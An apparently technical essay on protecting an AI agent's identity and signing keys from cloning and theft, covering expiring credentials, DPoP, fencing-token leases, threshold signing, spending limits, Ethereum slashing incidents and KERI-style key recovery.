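If a credential lasts 60 minutes and the agent renews it after 30, a copied credential has between 30 and 60 minutes left, or 45 on average. But if the agent can renew by presenting a secret from its own files, the clone can renew just as often because it has the same secret.

*Clawdentity* (Vemula, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft that expired in August 2026, describes this kind of renewal. The agent sends its current identity token and an access token to a registry, which checks both, confirms that nobody has revoked the agent, and returns a new identity token. A clone with all the agent's files has both tokens and the private key, so nothing in this exchange would stop it from renewing before someone notices the theft.

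Renewal therefore has to depend on something outside the copied files, such as the owner's approval, hardware attestation, or the hosting platform's record of where it started the agent. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) describes a scheme in which the platform signs a grant that the agent exchanges for access tokens. A clone running elsewhere would have to get the platform to sign a grant for it. If the platform does this for anyone with the right password, and the password is in the agent's files, the clone can get a grant too and the scheme adds no protection. A thief who can start programs on the original's machine may also pass every check.

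With these settings, 1,000 agents need 48,000 renewals a day. A bigger drawback is that the agents now depend on the issuing service. If it fails, the first agents stop after 30 minutes and the last after an hour. Halving the credential's lifetime halves both the time a thief can use it and the time the firm has to repair the service.

Kasselman and colleagues also forbid giving the language model access to the agent's credentials, so that nobody can prompt it to reveal them. This rule would have made METR's API key harder to steal.

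### Tokens that need a key

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, specifies the stricter kind of access token mentioned earlier, which works only with a private key.

1. The agent asks an authorization server for a token and signs a proof with its private key.
2. The server ties the token to the matching public key.
3. The agent signs a new proof for every request to the bank. The proof covers the type of request, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a digest of the token.
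4. The bank checks the proof and confirms that the token belongs to the same public key.

DPoP would therefore help against a leak of tokens alone, like the one at Moltbook, but not against an exact clone.

Even if the key is locked in a chip, an intruder can prepare proofs with future timestamps, as with signed orders. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a work computer and later uses them on another machine, beyond the bank's audit controls. The remedy is again for the server to require a fresh, unpredictable value that it supplies.

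The DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of the request, where a payment order would usually state the payee and amount. DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to protect the body, so the agent must also sign the order if the bank wants lasting evidence of its contents.

DPoP adds one signature to each request. To refuse repeated proofs, a server has to store each proof's identifier for as long as it would accept that proof, preferably only seconds or minutes. This is harder when several servers handle requests without sharing their records. Getting a new unpredictable value from the server can also require an extra exchange, unless the server sends it with its previous response.

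### Leases for one active instance

Expiring credentials and DPoP still let the original and the clone work side by side. To prevent that, the firm can run a coordinator that grants a lease, which is permission to act for a fixed time, to only one instance at once. Each new lease has a higher number, called a fencing token. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, shows why a time limit alone isn't enough:

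1. The first instance gets lease 33 and then freezes.
2. The lease expires, and a second instance gets lease 34.
3. The second instance sends a request with the number 34. The storage server carries it out and remembers the number.
4. The first instance resumes, unaware that its lease has expired, and sends a request with the number 33. The server refuses it because 33 is lower than 34.

The first instance can't avoid the problem by checking the time before it acts, because it may freeze between the check and the request. Programs have sometimes frozen for several minutes. The network can also delay a request, as in an incident at GitHub where messages were delayed by about 90 seconds.

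Adding the number to an existing system can be easy. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a coordinator used at Google, where this takes one new statement to obtain the lease, an extra parameter to carry the number, and another new statement to make the server refuse lower numbers.

Kleppmann and Burrows were mainly thinking of programs that crash or stall, so a firm worried about clones needs stricter rules. A clone could invent a high lease number, such as 1,000, and make the bank refuse everything the original sends with lower numbers. The coordinator should therefore sign each lease with a key that only it holds, and the bank should check the signature.

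A clone also has a copy of the current lease. Suppose leases last ten minutes, the original gets lease 33 at 10:00, and a thief copies its files at 10:03. Both instances can now use lease 33 until 10:10, and the bank will accept the lease number from either one.

The coordinator can separate the original and the clone at the next renewal if it requires the latest lease and issues a higher number each time, much as a service does with rotating refresh tokens. If the original renews at 10:08, it gets lease 34, and the coordinator refuses the clone's attempt to renew lease 33. The clone gets no lease of its own as long as the original keeps renewing on time. If the clone renews first, at 10:07, the coordinator refuses the original instead.

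An instance that has crashed may have lost its latest lease, so the coordinator also has to let an instance get a new lease without the old one once the old one has expired. A clone can use this rule whenever the original is slow to renew. The original can detect this if it keeps a list of its leases and the coordinator numbers each agent's leases separately. For example, an original that has held leases 33, 35 and 38 can infer that another instance held 34, 36 and 37.

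Suppose the original holds lease 33 when a network failure cuts it off from the coordinator at 10:05, but it can still reach the bank. At 10:10 the clone gets lease 34. The bank continues to accept lease 33 until it receives a request with the number 34, and a bank that the clone never contacts might accept lease 33 indefinitely. Banks can prevent this by also checking the expiry time in the signed lease, provided their clocks are accurate.

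If no instance can reach the coordinator, all payments stop when the last lease expires. Running the coordinator on several machines makes this less likely. Burrows reports that Chubby usually uses five machines, of which three must be working. If the leading machine fails, the others typically choose a new one within seconds, though this has taken up to 30 seconds. A ten-minute lease would normally outlast this delay.

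Several machines can still grant two leases at once if they rely on their clocks. Kleppmann finds this fault in Redlock, which requires an instance to get a lease from three out of five machines. Suppose the first instance gets a lease from machines A, B and C. If C's clock then jumps forward, C ends its part of the lease early, and the second instance can get a lease from C, D and E. Redlock also doesn't give each lease a rising number, which would let a bank refuse the older one. Redlock's designer published a rebuttal, but Kleppmann stands by his conclusion.

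The firm has to keep the coordinator running, and every bank has to store the highest lease number it has seen for each agent. The firm also can no longer run several replicas under the same lease.

### A key in two parts

The clone can ignore the lease if it finds a bank that doesn't check leases. Threshold signing avoids this problem by splitting the private key into shares. The agent's files contain only one share, so no instance can sign alone.

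Take the RSA key from the first example, with $n = 33$ and $d = 7$. The firm gives the agent the share 3 and gives a co-signing service the share 4. To sign an order with digest 4, they calculate:

Agent: $4^3 \bmod 33 = 31$.

Co-signer: $4^4 \bmod 33 = 25$.

Combined: $31 \times 25 \bmod 33 = 16$.

This is the same signature as before, because $4^3 \times 4^4 = 4^7$. The bank checks it with the same public key and doesn't need to know that there are two shares. In practice the shares are huge random numbers, and neither alone is enough to work out the key. ECDSA needs a more complicated exchange, because the two sides also have to split the nonce.

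A simpler arrangement is to give the co-signer its own complete key and have the bank require two signatures. But then every bank has to enforce the rule, because a clone can look for one that doesn't.

The co-signer can't tell which instance is asking, for the same reason the bank can't. But it sees every order that needs the agent's signature, whichever bank it is for. The clone that tried to borrow from a second bank would now need the co-signer's help to sign the loan agreement.

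The co-signer gives the firm one place to enforce its rules. It can keep all orders in a single numbered series and refuse a second order 101. KERI's witnesses do something similar, but a bank that doesn't ask for their receipts may still accept the second order, whereas an order that the co-signer refuses has no valid signature. The co-signer can also add up all payments and refuse any that would take the total above a limit, or wait for a person to approve them.

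The two sides can replace their shares without changing the public key. If the agent's share becomes 5 and the co-signer's becomes 2, the sum is still 7. A clone with the old share, 3, would get $4^3 \times 4^2 = 4^5$, which leaves a remainder of 1 instead of 16, and the bank would reject the signature. As with a ratchet, the clone can take part in the change before the original does and lock the original out.

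Every signature now takes a network exchange, and the agent can't sign while the co-signer is down. The firm can reduce the risk of such an outage stopping the agent by keeping a third share offline and using a scheme in which any two of the three shares are enough to sign. It also has to run the co-signer on a separate machine with a separate login, or pay someone else to do so, because a thief who can copy both shares has the whole key.

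### Human approval

Requiring the owner's approval helps against a clone only if the request reaches the owner by a route the clone doesn't control. Kasselman and colleagues describe an authorization server that sends a notification to the user's phone. They consider a confirmation in the agent's own window insufficient because the server itself has to grant the permission. Otherwise, a clone could claim that its owner had said yes. They acknowledge that their suggested protocol doesn't suit approval in the middle of a task, which may need further design work.

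The notification should show the payee and the amount, and the approval should cover only that order. Kasselman and colleagues use a similar restriction inside a service. A service that receives an access token can exchange it for a transaction token tied to one transaction and its amount. Someone who finds the transaction token in a log can't use it for a larger payment, but a clone that has the original access token could still start a new transaction.

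Having a person approve each order mostly just takes time. If the firm has 30 orders a month and each takes two minutes to approve, that's an hour a month. The larger risk is that a busy employee starts approving everything without checking. To reduce that risk, the firm could require approval only when the amount is unusually large or the payee is new. The clone could then still pay ordinary amounts to an existing payee such as Hallam Paper without approval, but a thief gains little from that.

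### Spending limits and time to detection

Suppose the firm has another agent that buys data and computing time, and the co-signer lets it spend $50 an hour. If the firm takes 24 hours to detect and block a clone, the most the clone can spend is

$$50 \times 24 = 1{,}200 \text{ dollars}.$$

The 24 hours have to include the time between the alarm and someone stopping the payments. If an alarm goes off at midnight and nobody reads it until nine, the delay adds $450.

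| Change | Most the clone can spend | Time the clone has for other harm | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,200 | 24 hours | None |
| Halve the limit to $25 an hour | $600 | 24 hours | The original may have to delay purchases |
| Halve the delay to 12 hours | $600 | 12 hours | More frequent checks, and someone to respond at night |
| Do both | $300 | 12 hours | Both of the above |

If the agent rarely spends more than $25 an hour, the firm should lower the spending limit first, because that only requires changing settings. Faster detection costs more but also reduces harm unrelated to spending.

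If 24 hours is only the average delay, the loss can be much larger. Under the earlier formula for random contact, 5% of clones would stay unnoticed for more than three days, long enough to spend over $3,600. A second limit of $2,000 a month would cap each month's loss, however long detection takes.

The total also depends on how the co-signer counts spending. If the $50 allowance resets on the hour, a clone active from 10:30 one morning to 10:30 the next can use 25 allowances, or $1,250. If three banks each enforce their own $50 limit, the total triples from $1,200 to $3,600. A limit that the agent enforces from its own files doesn't constrain a clone, because the thief can change the count or remove the check.

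The original's purchases count towards the same limit. If the original spends $20 every hour, the clone can take the other $30 an hour, or $720 a day, without causing a refusal. If the clone takes more, the co-signer will refuse some of the original's purchases, which gives the firm a reason to investigate.

The thief with METR's API key used roughly $1,190 worth of credits an hour. A limit of $50 an hour would have kept the three-week total to $25,200, but it would probably also have stopped METR's own work.

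The payment agent has a similar problem. If it pays 30 invoices of 400 euros on the last day of the month, it needs 12,000 euros that day and nothing on other days. An hourly limit high enough for that day would be far too high for the rest of the month. The firm could raise the limit only on payment days, but the clone probably has the schedule too. A list of approved payees and their account numbers would protect the firm better, as long as the agent can't change the list.

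The firm can also lower the limit when something looks odd, such as an unfamiliar network address. It might set a limit of $10 an hour until someone has called the owner, so that a false alarm delays a few purchases but doesn't shut the agent down. Kasselman and colleagues recommend similar responses to warning signs, including reducing an agent's permissions and making it obtain new tokens.

These sums cover only payments. A clone could also delete customer records, sign a contract worth far more than the hourly limit, or send insulting messages to the firm's largest supplier. The firm can delay some of these actions. If deletions take effect only after three days and the original makes contact once a day, the firm has about a 95% chance of detecting the clone in time, provided each contact would reveal the conflict. Messages usually can't wait that long, and a delay doesn't stop a thief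 from reading supplier prices in the copied memory. The firm can reduce that loss only beforehand, by keeping information the agent doesn't need out of its memory.

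## Do penalties for conflicting signatures work?

A lease or a strict witness is meant to prevent a second signature. Ethereum, a blockchain with its own currency (ETH), instead fines the owner of a key that has signed two conflicting messages, a penalty called slashing. Programs called validators maintain Ethereum by signing votes on which blocks of transactions belong in the chain, and each validator's owner must deposit at least 32 ETH. Validators are useful evidence about how penalties might work for AI agents because they sign automatically and their owners sometimes run one key in two places by mistake.

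### Which signatures conflict

Ethereum divides time into slots of 12 seconds and epochs of 32 slots, or 6.4 minutes. One validator proposes a block in each slot, and every validator votes once per epoch. A vote links a source checkpoint in the chain, which the validator regards as settled, to a later target checkpoint.

eth2book's *Part 3*, a commentary on Ethereum's specification, gives the exact test. Call the sources of two votes $s_1$ and $s_2$ and their targets $t_1$ and $t_2$, all measured in epochs. Two votes by one key conflict in either of these cases:

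- The votes differ but have the same target epoch, so $t_1 = t_2$.
- One vote surrounds the other, so $s_1 < s_2$ and $t_2 < t_1$. For example, a vote from epoch 10 to epoch 14 surrounds a vote from 11 to 13.

Signing two different blocks for the same slot is also an offence, as Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* explains.

A program can apply these rules to two signed messages without any other information about the validator. Anyone who has both messages can send them to the network as proof. A validator then includes the pair in a block, the other validators repeat the test, and the penalty follows automatically. The penalty doesn't depend on motive, so the owner loses the same amount after cheating, making a mistake or having the key stolen.

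A penalty can apply only if someone notices the conflicting signatures. One research paper, *Contract Enforcement and Decentralized Consensus*, claimed that many conflicting votes had gone unpunished. A reply with the same title reports that its author and others could not confirm the claim, and sets out to refute one of the paper's examples.

### What the owner loses

The current rules date from the Pectra upgrade, which CVJ.CH's *Ethereum Glamsterdam Upgrade* (2026) places in May 2025. Under Ethereum's *Electra*, the part of Pectra's specification that covers validators, the penalty has several stages:

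1. The validator immediately loses 1/4,096 of its balance, or 0.0078 ETH out of 32.
2. It has to leave the network, but its owner can't withdraw the remaining deposit for about 36 days. Meanwhile the network fines it for the votes it misses.
3. Halfway through this period, it pays a further penalty that depends on how many other validators the network has slashed around the same time.

If $B$ is the validator's balance, $S$ the total balance of the validators slashed in that period and $T$ the total balance of all validators, the further penalty is

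$$B \times \frac{\min(3S,\, T)}{T}.$$

Suppose $T$ is 30 million ETH. A validator with 32 ETH then pays:

| Slashed around the same time | Further penalty |
|---|---|
| 40 validators with 32 ETH each | 0.004 ETH |
| 1% of all deposits | 0.96 ETH |
| 10% of all deposits | 9.6 ETH |
| One third or more | 32 ETH, the whole deposit |

An isolated mistake therefore costs a validator little, while a coordinated attack can cost it its entire balance. Before Pectra, the immediate penalty was higher; *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* puts it at 1/32 of the balance, or 1 ETH for a validator with 32 ETH. Iashin notes in *Max Effective Balance Increase Slashing Risks in Pectra* that Pectra also lets owners combine up to 2,048 ETH in one validator. Under the old rule, a validator of that size would have lost 64 ETH at once, compared with 0.5 ETH now. Kiln's *pectra wtf* adds that the new rules are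 deliberately more lenient towards errors that don't threaten the network.

Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, would also bar slashed validators from proposing blocks, according to CVJ.CH. In late November 2026 it was still running only on test networks, and The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) gives no date for its launch on the main network.

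### Four accidents

| Date | Operator | Validators slashed | Cause | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2021 | Staked | 75 | Record of past signatures switched off | About 18 ETH |
| 13 April 2023 | RockLogic | 11 | Deleted keys came back after a restart | 13.77 ETH (projected) |
| 11 October 2023 | Launchnodes | 20 | Backup started while the original could still sign | 28.68 ETH (projected) |
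| 10 September 2025 | Ankr | 39 | Second instance started during maintenance | Not published |

The 2023 totals include the cost of shutting down other validators during the investigations.

RockLogic ran validators for Lido, a service that pools many people's deposits. Lido's *Post Mortem* describes how a database failure on 11 April stopped a cluster of machines that held 500 keys. RockLogic deleted the keys from that cluster, confirmed the deletion, and loaded them onto another. The first cluster came back on 12 April without any conflict, so the keys seemed to be gone. A day later, RockLogic updated and restarted the validator software, Prysm, and a bug reloaded the deleted keys. Wiping the first cluster would have prevented this.

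Launchnodes, another Lido operator, lost its connection to one data centre and switched to a backup in another. According to Lido's *Post Mortem* (2023), Launchnodes tried to disable the original by detaching some storage, but both instances could still reach the same signing program. Validators began to come back online at 15:47, and the first alarm followed at 15:53. The network slashed all 20 validators in ten consecutive slots, or two minutes. It could detect the conflict quickly because validators vote in public about 225 times a day. A bank would have far fewer chances to detect a cloned agent that contacts it once a day.

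Ankr's validators used SSV, a network that spreads one validator's work across several operators. SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025) reports that Ankr started a parallel instance outside SSV with the same keys. Splitting a key between several machines, as in threshold signing, doesn't help if the owner also uses the whole key elsewhere. EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025) also attributes the slashings to operator error. Ethereum slashed a fortieth validator that day, but SSV Network found only one of that validator's two conflicting votes in its own logs and had not established the cause.

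CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* reported a loss of 0.3 ETH for one validator and suggested that the total could exceed $52,000. This seems inconsistent with the current rules. If each validator held 32 ETH, the immediate penalty was 0.0078 ETH per validator, or $39 \times 0.0078 = 0.30$ ETH for all 39, so the reported 0.3 ETH may be the total for the group.

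Staked's accident was slightly different because the cause Staked named was lost memory rather than a second instance. The Block's *Seventy-five Eth2 validators got slashed this week due to a bug* (2021) reports that Staked had switched off Prysm's record of past signatures to improve performance, and puts the loss at 18 ETH, then worth about $30,000. TokenPost's *Staked Updates Post-Mortem Of ETH2 Slashing Event* gives the date of the accident and says that Staked promised its customers full compensation.

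### Did lower penalties make owners careless?

Most slashings happen by accident when two validator programs use one key, according to *Understanding slashing in Ethereum staking*, which Consensys wrote to promote its own validator service. Slashings are also rare. Rated's *Slashings* had counted 573 slashed keys in 151 events by June 2026, with losses of about 0.001% of all deposited ETH.

Pectra cut the immediate penalty by more than 99%, which offers a rough test of whether its size matters. Rated's figures imply that 50 keys were slashed in the year to June 2025, a period almost entirely under the old rules, and 92 in the following year. Excluding the 39 keys slashed in the Ankr accident, the second total is 53. The totals don't clearly show that owners became careless, but one accident can nearly double a year's total, so a modest effect could easily be hidden. Owners also still have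 other reasons to be careful, because a slashed validator has to leave the network and stops earning.

For an isolated mistake, those other costs are now larger than the immediate penalty. In the Launchnodes case, Lido projected that each validator would lose about 0.06 ETH in fines for missed votes, more than seven times today's immediate penalty, and another 0.08 ETH in missed rewards.

### Listening for a twin

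Many validator programs offer doppelganger protection, which Everstake, another operator, describes as a check for any other validator using the same key now or recently. When a program starts, it typically checks for votes signed with its key for two or three epochs (13 to 19 minutes) before signing anything. If it finds one, it doesn't start signing. This could have stopped RockLogic's restarted cluster, since the other cluster was voting all along. Lido's operators agreed to use the check where possible.

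The check fails if the original is offline while the backup listens, because the backup detects nothing and starts voting. When the original reconnects, it resumes voting without listening first, because a program listens only when it starts. Launchnodes' backup might have passed the check this way, since the original kept losing its connection.

Two programs that start together also fail to detect each other. After a power cut, both might start at 10:00, listen until 10:15, detect nothing, and begin to vote. Giving each a different random delay would make this less likely.

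The program that starts later stops, whoever owns it, so if a clone is already voting when the original restarts, the original stops. The thief can remove the check that would stop the clone.

The check is less useful for most agents because they sign less often. If a payment agent signs an average of one order a day at random times, a second instance that listens for 15 minutes has about a 1% chance of detecting an order. It would have to listen for three days to have a 95% chance. The second instance also needs a place where signed orders are visible, such as a public log, because banks don't publish payment orders.

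### A record of past signatures

Validators also keep a signing database, which lets them refuse a signature that would conflict with an earlier one. Consensys' *Slashing protection*, a manual page for the validator program Teku, gives rules that need only three stored numbers:

- The slot of a new block must be higher than that of the last block signed.
- The source of a new vote must be at least as high as the last source, and its target must be higher than the last target.

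Suppose the last vote went from epoch 11 to epoch 13. The program rejects another vote for 13 because the target isn't higher than the last one. It also rejects a vote from 10 to 14, because the source is lower and the new vote would surround the old one.

A record of past votes prevents conflicting signatures only if it moves with the key. Say a validator votes for epoch 500, and its owner then moves just the key to a new machine. The new program has no record of that vote. If it starts within the same epoch and sees a different version of the chain, it may sign a different vote for epoch 500. If it does, the network slashes the validator, even though its owner never ran two instances at once. The owner should stop the old program first, then move its latest record with the key, because an older copy might miss the final vote.

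Separate databases don't help when two instances are running, because each instance can obey its own record while their signatures conflict. To avoid this, several instances can share a database through Web3Signer, a program that signs on behalf of validators. According to Consensys' *Slashing protection* page for Web3Signer, the protection is on by default but owners can switch it off. Launchnodes was running without it. Kiln's *Ethereum anti slashing strategies* recommends several layers of protection because each one can miss something.

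A payment agent could use a similar database, run by ordinary software rather than the language model. It should be separate from the agent's backups, or restoring the agent would also erase the record of its latest orders. The database would protect the firm from its own mistakes, but a thief with the key could sign without consulting it, unless a co-signer holds part of the key and checks the record itself.

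### Signatures that reveal the key

In 2014, Bertram Poettering and Douglas Stebila proposed a harsher penalty that needs no deposit. With their double-authentication-preventing signatures, anyone who sees two conflicting signatures can calculate the private key. Each message has a subject, such as "order 101", and contents, such as the payee and amount. Two signatures conflict if their messages have the same subject but different contents.

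The method uses square roots modulo a number $n$, which are practically impossible to find without the prime factors of $n$. We can use $n = 33$ again as an example.

1. A hash function turns the subject into a series of public numbers, one for each binary digit of the message's digest. Suppose one of them is 4.
2. The signer reveals a square root of 4. If the digit is 0, it reveals 2. If the digit is 1, it reveals 13.
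3. The bank checks that $2^2 = 4$ or that $13^2 = 169$, which also leaves 4 after division by 33. A public test shows which kind of root it has received.
4. If the original and its clone sign different orders 101, their digests differ in at least one digit. An observer then has both 2 and 13.
5. The difference, 11, shares a factor with 33. The observer finds $33 = 3 \times 11$ and can now sign anything.

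With a 256-digit digest and a 2,048-bit $n$, the roots take up 64 kilobytes per signature. Later designs are much shorter.

Poettering and Stebila had certificate authorities in mind, the companies that vouch for websites. If a government orders an authority to sign a second, false certificate for a website, the authority can answer that doing so would expose its key and ruin its business. That argument works because the authority needs to keep its key secret, but someone who steals an agent's key already has a copy. If the clone signs order 101 first, the original's honest signature on its own order 101 creates a conflict, and anyone who sees both signatures can recover the key.

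### Would penalties work for agents?

Ethereum's rules cover only votes and blocks, and every validator uses the same format. Most of an agent's actions have no rule for when two of them conflict. Two payment orders with the same number conflict, but two emails to different suppliers or two searches of a customer database don't. A firm could number all its agent's actions in one series, but then it would risk a penalty whenever it restored a backup or ran replicas that were out of sync. In the earlier example with 1,000 restored backups and one clone, honest firms would receive nearly all the penalties.

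A deposit can still make a careless owner take precautions. Suppose a shared signing database costs 100 euros a year and cuts the annual chance of an accidental conflict from 5% to 1%. It pays for itself if

$$(0.05 - 0.01) \times \text{deposit} > 100,$$

so the deposit at risk has to exceed 2,500 euros. The penalty also has to reach the person who can prevent the mistake. Launchnodes reimbursed Lido's depositors itself, but after RockLogic's accident Lido used its own cover fund to compensate them.

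Penalties also suit Otsuka and colleagues' example of a dishonest operator who runs one identity hundreds of times to inflate a vote. If the rules allow one vote per identity, two different votes from that identity in the same poll prove cheating, and the operator loses the deposit.

A thief has no deposit to lose. Forced removal from the network may end the thief's income, but the thief can keep using the key and avoid removal by not signing conflicting messages. The thief can also sign conflicting messages on purpose, or threaten to unless the owner pays. An owner with many keys is especially vulnerable because Ethereum's penalty rises with the number of validators slashed.

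An incident at MetaMask, a company that runs validators for customers, shows the scale of that risk. In September 2026 the block rewards of 18 validators went to an unknown address. Protos' *MetaMask unstakes $1.4B of ETH after validator rewards stolen* reports that less than $1,000 was involved, but that MetaMask withdrew 17,000 validators with 523,000 ETH as a precaution. According to a Thai-language HeadTopics report, the company said it had corrected a setting and found no sign of a breach affecting deposits or withdrawal keys. Neither report says that anyone copied the signing keys.

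If a thief had copied the keys of all 17,000 validators and signed conflicting votes, the further penalty with 30 million ETH deposited would have been

$$523{,}000 \times \frac{3 \times 523{,}000}{30{,}000{,}000} \approx 27{,}000 \text{ ETH},$$

or about $73 million at the price Protos used. Withdrawing the validators doesn't end the danger at once, because the network can still slash a validator for about 27 hours after it leaves, as eth2book explains.

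A generous reward for reporting conflicts would make theft more attractive. If whoever reported a conflict got half of a 2,500-euro deposit, a thief could sign two different orders numbered 101, report them, and collect 1,250 euros. Ethereum pays only 1/4,096 of the slashed validator's balance for a report, and Rated says the reward is small so that people don't send false reports for profit. For agents, a small reward would also remove the thief's incentive, but it would give outsiders less reason to look for conflicts.

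## After a conflict, which copy keeps the identity?

Suppose the payment agent's bank now has two different orders numbered 101, both with valid signatures. The bank can tell from them that there is a conflict, but not which order came from the original, because the original and the clone have the same key and the same first 100 orders.

Knowing which order came first doesn't help either. If the original signs once a day on average, at random times, and the thief needs an hour to start the clone, the clone signs first with probability $e^{-1/24}$, or about 96%.

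The firm may also have signed both orders itself. Trust Over IP's *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* specification, version 1.0, warns that an observer may be unable to tell a stolen key from a dishonest owner. A firm that regrets order 101 could sign a second one and blame a thief, so the bank can't take the firm's word for which order is genuine.

### Suspend, keep the first version, or ask someone else

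The bank can suspend the identity so neither instance can act. Under version 1.0 of KERI, a verifier must not trust an identifier with two conflicting histories until its owner has reconciled them. Suspension stops further fraud, but a thief can trigger it with a single signature. A competitor could keep a clone idle for months, then sign a second order 101 on the morning of an important deadline. Suspension also makes the clone useless, which matters to a thief who wants a steady income but not to one who wants to stop the firm or has already been paid.

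The bank can instead keep the version it saw first and ignore the other. This protects old records well, since someone who steals the key next year can't replace an order the bank already has. With new orders, the rule favours whoever is faster, usually the thief. Two banks may also see different versions first, and each would then keep a different one.

Alternatively, the bank can ask an authority outside the copied state, such as the firm's owner or the holder of a recovery key, which copy should keep the identity. The thief's best move is then to attack that authority, for example by calling the bank and posing as the owner. The clone may also have access to the channel the bank uses to verify the authority. For example, the payment agent reads the firm's mail, so if the bank confirms the owner's identity by sending a code to that mailbox, the clone can read the code too.

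KERI keeps the first version of an ordinary event but lets the holder of a recovery key overrule it.

### Committing to the next key in advance

*Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (Smith, 2019) introduced this recovery method, called pre-rotation, where "rotation" means replacing a key. The owner creates the next key pair before it is needed and publishes only a digest of the next public key. A simple example of a digest is the last two digits of a number's square.

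1. The firm creates two key pairs, with the public keys 17 and 21. The first event in the agent's log contains 17 and the digest of 21, which is 41 because $21^2 = 441$.
2. The agent gets the private key that belongs to 17. The firm writes down the other pair and locks it in a safe.
3. The agent signs events 1 to 100. A thief then copies its files, and the clone gets its own event 101 into the log.
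4. The firm takes the second pair out of the safe and creates a third, with the public key 36. It publishes a rotation event, also numbered 101, which reveals 21 and contains the digest of 36, which is 96. It signs this event with the private key that belongs to 21.
5. The bank squares 21, gets 41, and accepts the new key.

The clone can't publish a rival rotation because it knows only the digest 41. (With this toy digest it could find other numbers that fit, such as 29, but a real hash function makes that practically impossible.)

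Under Trust over IP's recovery rules, the firm's rotation replaces the clone's event 101. The clone's event and everything after it stay in the log as a disputed branch, and new events follow the rotation. If the original had unknowingly added orders after the clone's event, the firm has to sign them again. A rotation can replace ordinary events only as far back as the previous rotation, and an ordinary event can't replace anything.

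### When the clone changes the key first

Pre-rotation fails if the next key was among the agent's files. The clone can then publish the rotation itself, commit to a further key that only the thief has, and replace the old witnesses, so they don't prevent the takeover. When the firm publishes its own rotation, verifiers that have seen the thief's version treat the firm as the impostor, because one rotation can't normally replace another. Trust over IP describes this kind of takeover as effectively irreversible.

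The next key can easily end up in the wrong place. Software that replaces keys on a schedule needs access to the next one, and a backup of the agent's whole folder includes any key in it.

Many simpler systems, such as Glaz's chain of session certificates, let the current key approve its own successor, so a clone needs only that key to approve a successor before the original does. A verifier that sees the new key can't tell whether the original replaced it to repair the identity or a clone replaced it to take over.

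Trust over IP's custodial rotation fits an AI agent well. The agent holds only the signing key, while the owner keeps the rotation keys and can revoke the agent's signing authority without its cooperation. The new signing key and the owner's rotation keys both sign the change, but the rotation keys can't sign orders. The owner can also require any two of three rotation keys, so that a thief can't make the change with one stolen key and the owner still can after losing one.

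As another safeguard, the firm can give itself an identifier and make the agent's identifier depend on it. A change to the agent's key then counts only if the firm's log contains a digest of that change, so a thief who has both of the agent's keys still needs the firm's approval. If the thief tricks the firm into approving one change, the firm can approve a replacement, but only while the thief's change is the latest. After a second approved change, the original no longer has the key needed for recovery.

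### Three days to undo a takeover

The AT Protocol, which underlies the social network Bluesky, already uses a related method. PLC Directory's *did:plc Method Specification* (2025) describes the protocol's main type of account identifier. Each identifier has one to five rotation keys, ranked by authority. Any of them can change the account's keys, but a higher-ranked key can undo a lower-ranked key's change within 72 hours. It can also undo a deactivation in that time, so a thief with a lower-ranked key can't destroy the identity immediately.

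By default, the company that hosts the account holds the only rotation key. The AT Protocol project explains in its account recovery guide how users can add their own key, ranked above the host's, and keep it in a password manager or on paper. The project considers this unnecessary for most users of a reputable host, and warns that anyone who obtains the key could take control of the identity.

Suppose the payment agent had a lower-priority rotation key among its files and the firm kept a higher-priority one on paper. If the clone changed the keys on day 2, the firm would have until day 5 to undo the change. Day 6 would be too late, because the thief would presumably have removed the paper key from the list.

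Unlike pre-rotation in KERI, this lets an owner undo a rotation as well as an ordinary event, but only if the owner notices it within three days. It also relies on one central directory to apply the rules. PLC Directory acknowledges that its server could present the wrong branch if an identifier's history forks. Anyone can download the full record, including changes that a higher key has undone, and check the server's decision.

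### Lost keys and revoked keys

The 1F916 Protocol Project, whose public log for agents appeared earlier, also requires owners to prepare in advance. If an agent loses all its keys, its owner can recover the identity only through an authority named in the log before the loss. The authority can be a group of keys of which a set number must sign, a rotation key kept offline, or a signed commitment to a successor. Without such an authority, the registry must not attach a new key to the old identity as if nothing had happened. If an administrator restores the agent anyway, the log must record this as an administrative decision.

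This rule is harsh on an owner who has only lost a disk, but a more lenient one would also help a thief, as it does with Signal's sessions.

The project prefers that a revocation be signed by the key being revoked. A revocation can also rely on the registry login alone, but the log must label it as weaker. A clone can always sign a revocation because it holds the key, while an owner whose disk has failed may have only the login. A thief could therefore revoke the agent's key to stop the agent from working. Verifiers should still accept a signed revocation, since either the owner wants the key out of use or a thief has it. The recovery authority then decides who gets the new key, so an owner who never named a recovery authority may lose the identity.

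The registry also records how the owner stores each key, for example with the agent itself, with a platform, or in a hardware security module. Verifiers must show this next to the result of every signature check. A bank could use it to decide how much to rely on a signature made before a revocation.

### Six days with a stolen key

Suppose the original signs one order a day with its usual bank, and the clone uses a second bank. The firm learns of the clone on the morning of day 5, when the second bank calls about a loan, and stops the original at once. The firm publishes the revocation early on day 6.

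| Day | What happens | Orders signed by the original | Orders signed by the clone | Status after revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | Normal work | One a day | None | Sound, if a record shows they existed before the copying |
| 0 | Thief copies the files | None | None | |
| 1 | Clone is idle | 1 | None | In doubt |
| 2 to 4 | Clone signs agreements | 3 | 3 | In doubt |
| 5 | Firm discovers the clone | None | 1 | In doubt |
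| 6 onwards | Key is revoked | None | Any number | Invalid |

Eight signatures are in doubt, and half of them are genuine. The order from day 1 is in doubt because only the thief knows that the clone had not signed anything yet.

The firm probably doesn't know about day 0 either. The second bank's papers show that someone had the key by day 2, but the theft could have happened weeks earlier. A cautious verifier would doubt every signature made after the firm last had good reason to believe the key was safe, perhaps when it last replaced the key.

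The firm can compare the eight orders with its own records and use its new key to sign a list of the four genuine ones. That helps the usual bank, which has no reason to dispute those four. The list isn't enough for the second bank, because a dishonest firm would also leave off an expensive loan.

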